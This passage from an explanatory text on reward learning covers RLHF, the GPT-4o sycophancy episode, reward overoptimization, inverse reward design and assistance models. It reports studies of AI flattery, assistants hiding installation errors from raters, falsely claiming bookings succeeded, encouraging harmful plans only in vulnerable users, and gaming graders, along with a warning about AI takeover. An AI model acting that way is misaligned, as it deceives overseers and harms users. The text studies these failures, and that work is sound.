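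Most of these answers also came from a program. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) observes that most robotics research on preferences uses a known reward in place of people because of the cost, and *SPEAR* (2026) calls this kind of training unrealistic. A simulated rater usually prefers the clip with the higher total reward, sometimes with a little random noise, as the summed-reward formula assumes. Such experiments can show which method produces better questions, but they cannot test whether the formula describes people. When Zhou and Biyik tried answers from a crowd of real people, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to the raters wanting different things, since their own method is designed to learn one person's preferences.

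## Learned rewards in chat assistants

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 is first trained on web pages to predict which words are likely to come next. The most likely continuation of a question is often not a helpful answer. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, but people can compare two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that taught Hopper to backflip, learns from such comparisons, and it therefore became the standard way to turn text predictors into assistants.

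In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors providing the feedback.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula.
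3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The last step also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_0$ the model before this step and $\pi$ the model in training, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$r(x, y) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

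An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs $\lambda \ln 10$, or $2.3\lambda$. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A little calculus shows that the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\lambda\big),$$

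which is noisily rational choice again, weighted by the starting model's habits. Suppose that model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. With $\lambda = 1$, training raises the share of flattering answers to 23%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it raises it to 94%. The penalty holds back good and bad changes alike, because it contains no information about whether the reward model is right.

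The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues note that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even this group had no single standard. They also prioritized helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one the researchers cared about most.

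### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that served many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such sycophancy as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

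OpenAI published two explanations of the failure. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on May 2, 2025, with more about the training. By then, ChatGPT's models learned from a mixture of reward signals. OpenAI chose and weighted these for several aims, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' enjoyment and agreement with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

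The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

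A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1. If the thumbs signal makes up 40% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.76. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75, so training will favour it. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights or describe a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that signal.

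OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The company had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That was weaker evidence than it appeared, because these trials partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to get good ratings. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

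The company then said it would treat problems such as deception, made-up facts and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned earlier trials with volunteers. It also said it would revise its feedback to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should penalise advice people come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval and takes longer to collect.

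### Optimising a fitted reward too hard

Flattery is one example of a general problem with fitted rewards. Their errors matter more the harder a policy optimises them. Measuring this effect with people would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to measure how good the policies really were.

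The simplest way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting model is then $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 when $n$ is 1,000. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for the best of } n, \qquad R = d\,(a - b \ln d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the smaller reward model and its data. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, while the smaller model's own score keeps climbing. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for instance, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, or about 150 answers. Choosing from more than that makes the chosen answer worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

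Random error alone would not produce this fall. Suppose a fitted score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise have the same bell-shaped spread around zero. An answer with a fitted score of 2 then has an average true score of 1, and one with a fitted score of 4 has an average true score of 2. Both fitted scores are too high, but the answer with the higher one is still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that the real errors must have a different pattern. Perhaps the reward model scores answers wrongly when they are unlike those it was trained on, and heavy optimisation produces such answers.

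In these experiments, the penalty for drifting gave no more protection than stopping the training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the achievable improvement depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and on the divergence $K$ that the designer allows. It grows roughly as

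$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}.$$

Beyond $K \approx \ln M$, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimisation. Increasing $M$ from 30,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about a tenth. The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model again took the place of people. The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

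A reward model that is accurate on the data can still cause these problems, because training changes how often the assistant gives each answer. Suppose the starting model writes a certain flattering falsehood once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points. About two in 10,000 random pairs include the falsehood, so the reward model can be right about 99.98% of comparisons. Making the falsehood almost certain adds a penalty of $\lambda \ln 10{,}000$, or $9.2\lambda$, for moving away from the starting model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.92 and the gain in reward is 5, so the trained assistant gives the falsehood nearly every time.

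Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind by Zhu and colleagues. A policy trained on the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail, while one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough. A pessimistic reward gives lower scores to answers that the comparisons barely cover. In the example, it would lower the score of the rare falsehood until someone had compared it with other answers.

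### Raters who cannot see everything

These errors all come from having too little of the right data. A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from unlimited data if the raters see only part of what the agent does. The robot hand misled its raters by accident, because from the camera's angle it seemed to grasp the object. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when raters' partial view will cause this problem.

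In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages from the CUDA installation, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

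The driver alone is worth 1 to the rater, and both packages together are worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4, and hiding the failure lowers the total by a further $r$. If $r = 1$ and a rater who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the rater values that log at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.4$.

| What happened | True return | Return the rater infers |
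|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 1 | 0.4 |
| Driver and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | 0.4 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an honest attempt is worth 3.5 on average and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 3. The rater also values the honest attempt at 3.5 but values the one with hidden errors at 5.7, so standard RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors, however many comparisons the rater makes. Hiding a failure looks better to the rater than showing it whenever the rater's suspicion is below $5/(5 + r)$, which is 83% here.

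Too much suspicion can teach an assistant to give more detail than the rater wants. In another example, NumPy leaves no message in the log when it installs successfully, so a distrustful rater assumes the assistant never tried to install it. The assistant learns to print a long log as proof. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call making results look better than they are deceptive inflation. They proved that when the state fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

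The theorem assumes a rater who compares clips without knowing the agent's policy. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would allow for the hidden errors and give correct feedback. Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the rater believes after seeing each log. The algorithm then learned the best policy in three of four simulated cases where the standard method had failed. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same with or without the hiding command, so the comparisons cannot show that the rater values the two differently. In practice, a designer would also have to find out what real raters believe.

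### Training on users' own approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the risks of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used feedback from users simulated by other language models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

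In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about errors, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded, much as one would expect from Lang's example. In a therapy setting, some users wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage those plans.

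Most people would not reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to it. The model received a short background for each user, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and appropriate advice to everyone else, because a model earns the most reward by giving each group the response it approves of. A test that averages over users will mostly measure good advice, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

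The obvious precautions helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing safety data into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The team also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

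Williams and colleagues simulated these users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They also note that paid raters offer less opportunity for targeting, since the model usually has no information about them. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that training that includes real users' approval can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes the more worrying result from the simulations, in which an assistant singled out vulnerable people and behaved well with the rest.

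### Written principles and trained graders

If approval is an unreliable guide, developers can write down what a good answer should be like and train a model to apply it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works from a written list of principles called a constitution. In its original form, a language model compares answers by one of these principles, and its choices replace human judgements of harmfulness when the developers fit a reward model. A more detailed version uses a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. The reward is then

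$$R(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(x, y),$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if a grading model decides that the answer meets point $i$, and 0 otherwise. A rubric for advice on chest pain might award 5 points for telling the person to get urgent help and 2 for asking about other symptoms, and deduct 3 for inventing a statistic.

People specify the rubric's points and their weights $w_i$, while how the grader judges what counts as "urgent help" is learned. The specified part of the reward is easy to inspect and change, but both parts have weaknesses. If the rubric omits something, the assistant isn't rewarded for providing it. If the grader scores a confident tone as if it were evidence, optimisation will produce a confident tone. Williams and colleagues tested several filters, including one that gave GPT-4o-mini a constitution-like prompt, and none was clearly the best.

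OpenAI's Model Spec is also a written standard that models have to learn to follow. It already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, but the weighting of the reward signals led the model away from that principle. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest about what they know and do, help people decide and act for themselves, and show care for those their work affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

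OpenAI's Model Spec still fixes who can direct the model and within what limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A chain of command determines which instruction applies in a conflict. But OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations and memories, to understand what people want, which leaves more for the model to infer.

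How well models will do this is uncertain. OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Such examples don't show a model or a grader where to draw the line in difficult cases.

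Paul Christiano, who led the backflip research, doubts that better grading will be enough. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that one of his concerns is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

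The studies in this section support the part of Christiano's warning about grading. Models learn to exploit a grader's blind spots, and a filter that blocks one trick can lead them to learn a subtler one. The studies provide much less evidence about a takeover within three years, which also depends on how quickly AI improves and whether people can still intervene. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because users and staff could recognise it, and then restored the older model. Christiano is concerned about systems whose failures would be harder to recognise and reverse.

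### Are preferences the right target?

These problems all concern how to turn people's judgements into a reward. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think the aim itself is wrong. They criticise what they call preferentist assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, and that an aligned AI should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or the combined preferences of many people.

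Part of their case is that a single number cannot represent everything people value. Suppose someone who has written a poor first novel cannot say whether they would prefer a frank review or an encouraging one. If they valued the two equally, correcting a spelling mistake in the frank review should make them prefer it. They may still be unable to choose, because candour and encouragement matter to them in different ways. No reward function can describe this, since it must either rank one review above the other or score them equally, and the slightest improvement to one would break a tie.

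People form preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as circumstances change. A model that learns only their choices misses these reasons, which would help it in new situations. Pooling many people's choices also hides how their preferences differ. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a single Bradley–Terry reward will score short answers higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, the trained assistant will give almost everyone short answers.

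Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still use learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another. They argue that a general assistant should instead meet the standards that suit its role, as a good human assistant would, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. The GPT-4o update seems to fit their argument, because many users liked its flattering answers even though flattery falls short of what a good assistant should do.

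A defender of preferences can argue that OpenAI measured the wrong preference in this episode. Users liked each flattering reply, but they also wanted advice that would serve them well later. The company's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows this reasoning. The defender can add that applying standards for a role still requires someone to decide whether a particular answer was tactful or evasive. The practical way to teach a model the difference is to collect people's judgements of examples, which brings back fitted rewards and graders that models can fool.

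This reply is convincing about the method but less so about the target. Asking raters "which answer do you like?" is different from asking "which answer would a good assistant give?", even if the same algorithm learns from both. The second question lets a rater mark down an answer they enjoyed. It also makes the choice of standard explicit, so people can argue about it, whereas with a count of thumbs-up, a standard is adopted without discussion. InstructGPT's contractors already worked from written instructions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harm, so their comparisons were partly judgements against a standard. OpenAI and its contractors had set that standard without the wider agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

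## A written reward read as evidence: the lava experiment

Designers usually write a reward with particular surroundings in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer whose robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. The engineer expects lawns and dirt paths, so the reward covers only grass, dirt and the target. The robot then comes across lava. The reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally will drive through it if that is the shortest way.

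This is another incomplete proxy of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the written reward instead of replacing it with one learned from demonstrations or comparisons, but they have the robot treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. How far the robot should trust this evidence depends on where the designer expected to use the reward.

### What the designer's reward reveals

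Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the reward they really have in mind. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the true reward and $\tilde\theta$ the weights the designer wrote down. If $\mu(\tilde\theta)$ lists the feature totals that the robot accumulates in the training environment when it optimises the written reward, then

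$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\mu(\tilde\theta)\big).$$

This is noisily rational choice again, with $\beta$ measuring how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule gives the robot's belief about the true reward:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\mu(\tilde\theta)\big)}{Z(\theta)}\,P(\theta), \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\theta'} \exp\big(\beta\,\theta\cdot\mu(\theta')\big).$$

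The sum runs over every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose each step lowers the reward by 1, and the training map has a shortcut over two squares of grass and a dirt path that takes four more steps. The true penalty for a square of grass is either 3 or 1, with equal probability. The designer chooses between a reward that sends the robot along the dirt path and one that sends it over the grass, and writes the first. If the true penalty is 3, the dirt path is better by 2, and a designer with $\beta = 1$ writes this reward 88% of the time. If the true penalty is 1, the grass is better by 2, and the designer writes this reward 12% of the time. The robot therefore puts probability 0.88 on the higher penalty. Any penalty above 2 sends the robot along the dirt path, so the exact number the designer wrote for grass doesn't matter.

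Suppose the true weight for lava could be −5, 0 or +5 per square, again with equal probability. The training map has no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero, both in the numerator and in $Z$. Unlike its belief about grass, the robot's belief about lava stays at one third for each value, even though the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

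### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the straight path to the target crosses two squares of lava and saves four steps. Compared with going round, crossing is worth −6, 4 or 14, depending on the lava weight. The average is 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of rewards $\theta_i$ from its belief and choose the route $\xi$ that does best when every square counts at its worst:

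$$\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, \theta_i \cdot \phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of square $s$. In the example, the worst case for crossing is −6, so the robot goes round.

This rule needs a reference point. The calculation above set the value of going round to 0 under every candidate reward. Setting the value of crossing to 0 instead makes going round worth 6, −4 or −14, and the same rule then sends the robot through the lava. The researchers tried several reference points, including the robot's starting position. The average of the features the robot would have met in training worked best, and it makes the robot favour routes like those in its training. They suspect this reference point worked because the test maps were very similar to the training maps.

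Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen. If the unfamiliar squares held gold, the robot's belief would be the same and it would go round them too. This caution does little harm when a safe detour exists. Where every route contains something new, a robot that measures rewards against its starting position may stay where it started. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will have to ask the designer questions.

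### The Lavaland experiment

The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. They compared how often robots entered lava squares when they used inverse reward design with how often a robot did so when it optimised the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but the designer had never considered it. In a second version, two sensors each identified the terrain. They always agreed in training, but in the test one classified lava as grass and the other as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised. CoastRunners has the same structure, with points and progress as the two signals that stopped agreeing.

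The other versions were harder because the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers for each square, in a pattern that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target a reward of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and fitted a formula to 1,000 examples of these three. The examples included no lava, so the formula's score for it was arbitrary. But many other formulas score the three familiar terrains in much the same way and give lava different scores, so the cautious robot still avoided it.

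Inverse reward design did substantially better than taking the reward literally. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had to give each lava square one of these three, and on most maps it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target.

These designers were simulated, and the model treats their mistakes as independent random errors. Real designers can share a systematic error, as most of Booth and colleagues' participants did when they overlooked how rewards add up. The robot's prior must also include something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by colour, perhaps no weighted sum of colours would match the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any family of true rewards for which the robot can approximate its belief,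 but someone still has to choose the family.

Calculating $Z$ also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan a route for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation turns the problem back into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in training under the written reward, treats that behavior as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them.

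### Many kinds of feedback as choices

If writing a reward is a noisily rational choice, other things people do may be as well. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formula for all of them. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and a function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, which has a reward:

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, R_\theta(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, R_\theta(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

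If an option could lead to several behaviours, $R_\theta$ is their average reward. The kinds of feedback differ only in $C$ and $\psi$:

| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Gives a demonstration | Everything they could have demonstrated | The demonstration itself |
| Pushes a robot arm | Every push they could have given | The planned movement, bent smoothly to fit the push |
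| Switches the robot off | Switch it off or leave it on | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Writes a reward | Every reward they could have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |

To infer what someone wants from what they chose to say, a robot also needs to consider what else they could have said. A robot told "do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

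If the choices are independent once $\theta$ is known, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta_i$ for each kind:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(c_i \mid \theta).$$

Suppose the robot from the earlier example shows its designer two clips. In the first it crosses one square of lava, and in the second it goes round, which takes two more steps. The designer prefers the second. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of this answer is 95% if lava is worth −5, 12% if it is worth 0 and 0.1% if it is worth +5. The robot's probability that lava is harmful rises from 33% to 89%. The clips contain no grass, so its probability that the grass penalty is high stays at 0.88, based on the written reward alone. The probability that the grass penalty is high and lava is harmful is now 0.88 × 0.89 = 0.78.

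Jeon and colleagues combined a written reward with a correction and a comparison on a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate rewards. A written reward that worked in two environments ruled out many of them, but some of the rest led to bad behavior in two new environments. After someone improved one movement and compared two others, every remaining candidate produced the best movement in all four environments.

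In another of their simulations, demonstrations taught the robot most at the start and comparisons were better for refining the result, which fits the order Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow the possible rewards further than demonstrations, because a demonstration only shows that one behaviour is better than others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank behaviour from different starting points.

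Combining several kinds of feedback does not always produce a better agent in practice. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of which situations are good. They trained a reward model on each and averaged the models' predictions. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. On the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than a typical single kind. Averaging separate models is simpler than multiplying probabilities, so these results are weak evidence against the formula itself.

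### What an unbroken vase reveals

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot whose owner tells it to cross a room to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the middle. The owner has been walking around this room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if they didn't care about it.

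The robot has not seen the owner's past actions, so it adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led to the present state $s_0$:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

Suppose an owner who doesn't care about the vase has a 50% chance of breaking it in any week, and one who does care has a 5% chance. If the robot initially thinks both kinds of owner are equally likely, seeing the vase intact after one week raises its probability that the owner cares to 66%. After four weeks, that probability is 93%. The robot learns much less from a carpet, because it looks the same whether or not people like walking on it.

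In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues compared this method with two that penalise the robot for changing things. All three protected the vase. In another test, a toy train was running and one of its two batteries was gone. The new method inferred that the owner wanted the train to run and didn't mind using up batteries, so the robot delivered the second battery even when its instructions mentioned only the door. The other methods penalised using the battery, so the robot let the train stop.

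The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that the owner cared about it, so the robot walked into it. The robot did better when it didn't know where the owner had started, because it then considered routes that would have taken the owner past the vase.

The present state is also usually among the best states under the inferred reward, since the robot assumes that people have already arranged things as they like them. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a status quo bias. A cleaning robot that finds crumbs on the floor might infer that its owner likes crumbs. Shah and colleagues therefore added the written reward to the inferred one:

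$$R = R_{\text{inferred}} + \lambda R_{\text{written}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough for the robot to clean up the crumbs but small enough for it to spare the vase, and the researchers tuned it by hand. They also assumed that the robot knew exactly how its actions affect the world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that knowledge with neural networks that reconstruct earlier actions, and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it.

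### Wrong options and wrong β

A shared formula makes it easy to add new kinds of evidence, but each kind needs its own option set, and people rarely say which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

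In random tests on grid worlds, a wrong assumption about which options the person had chosen from usually made no difference to the robot's behaviour, but a few cases were very bad. The worst came when the robot wrongly thought the best option had been available, and the actual and assumed sets of options each contained some missing from the other. The robot could then become confident in nearly the opposite of the true reward. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere, so it learned a very inaccurate reward.

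Inverse reward design has a similar weakness because the robot must know where the designer tested the reward. In the earlier example, suppose the robot wrongly believes that the training map included the two-square lava crossing. It would then treat a reward that omits lava and sends it across as strong evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava. The probability it assigns to lava being harmful would fall from 33% to about 0.1%, so the omission would no longer make it cautious.

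The other assumption is the value of $\beta$. Suppose lava is harmful, but the person comparing the two clips is careless, with a true $\beta$ of 0.1. They will choose the clip with lava 43% of the time. If they do, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ will lower its probability that lava is harmful from 33% to less than 3%, while one that uses the right value will lower it only to about 26%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating $\beta$ is especially harmful and that estimating it from the person's behaviour helps. When the robot multiplies the likelihoods from several kinds of feedback, a $\beta$ that is too high for one kind also lets errors in that kind outweigh good evidence from the others.

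Multiplying also assumes that the choices are independent, which may not hold when people can pick how to give feedback. If someone switches the robot off instead of pushing it onto another path, perhaps every path they could have pushed it onto led through lava. Jeon and colleagues treat the choice between kinds of feedback as another noisily rational choice, with its own $\beta$. In their simulations, the robot learned more this way, but it learned badly if the person had picked the kind of feedback at random.

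### Asking the designer about new cases

With worst-case planning, the robot handles its uncertainty alone after deployment. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have it consult the designer during development. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, and the robot infers which true rewards could explain it. The robot then searches a large collection of simulated environments for the one where it would learn the most about the true reward from a revised reward. The designer revises the reward to work in that environment, and the process repeats.

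The researchers tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with a reward made of six features. Fourteen robotics experts from their institution wrote rewards over four rounds. Letting the robot choose the environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, than choosing them at random or picking the most crowded ones. In one environment, a fairly empty road with two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. In others, the car narrowly missed an obstacle, which broke none of the researchers' seven rules but was clearly not what a designer would want.

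This lets the designer say whether an unfamiliar thing is lava or gold, which the robot cannot learn through caution alone. But the robot can only ask about environments in its collection. If none of them contains lava, it will not ask about lava, and it will still need to be cautious when it meets lava after deployment.

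## Helping without knowing the goal: assistance as a POMDP

In a simple computer game, a player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something, such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, and an open door closes after one step. Before each of the player's turns, a computer assistant can open a door, which saves the player an action if they want to use that door. The assistant sees the whole grid and everything the player does, but it doesn't know what the player is trying to fetch.

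In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) used this game to test a general model of helping. The robot in Lavaland had to handle its uncertainty alone, but here a person is already doing the task, so the assistant can learn what they want from their first few moves and help with the rest.

### The person as part of the environment

Fern and colleagues call their model a hidden-goal MDP. It has a set of states, a finite set of goals, a set of actions for the person, and a set of actions for the assistant that usually includes doing nothing. At the start of each episode the person has some goal $g$, and the assistant knows only how likely each goal is. The two then take turns acting. The reward $R(s, g, a)$ depends on the person's goal and counts the actions of both, so the assistant scores well only by making the person's task easier. The person follows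 a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which does not have to be good.

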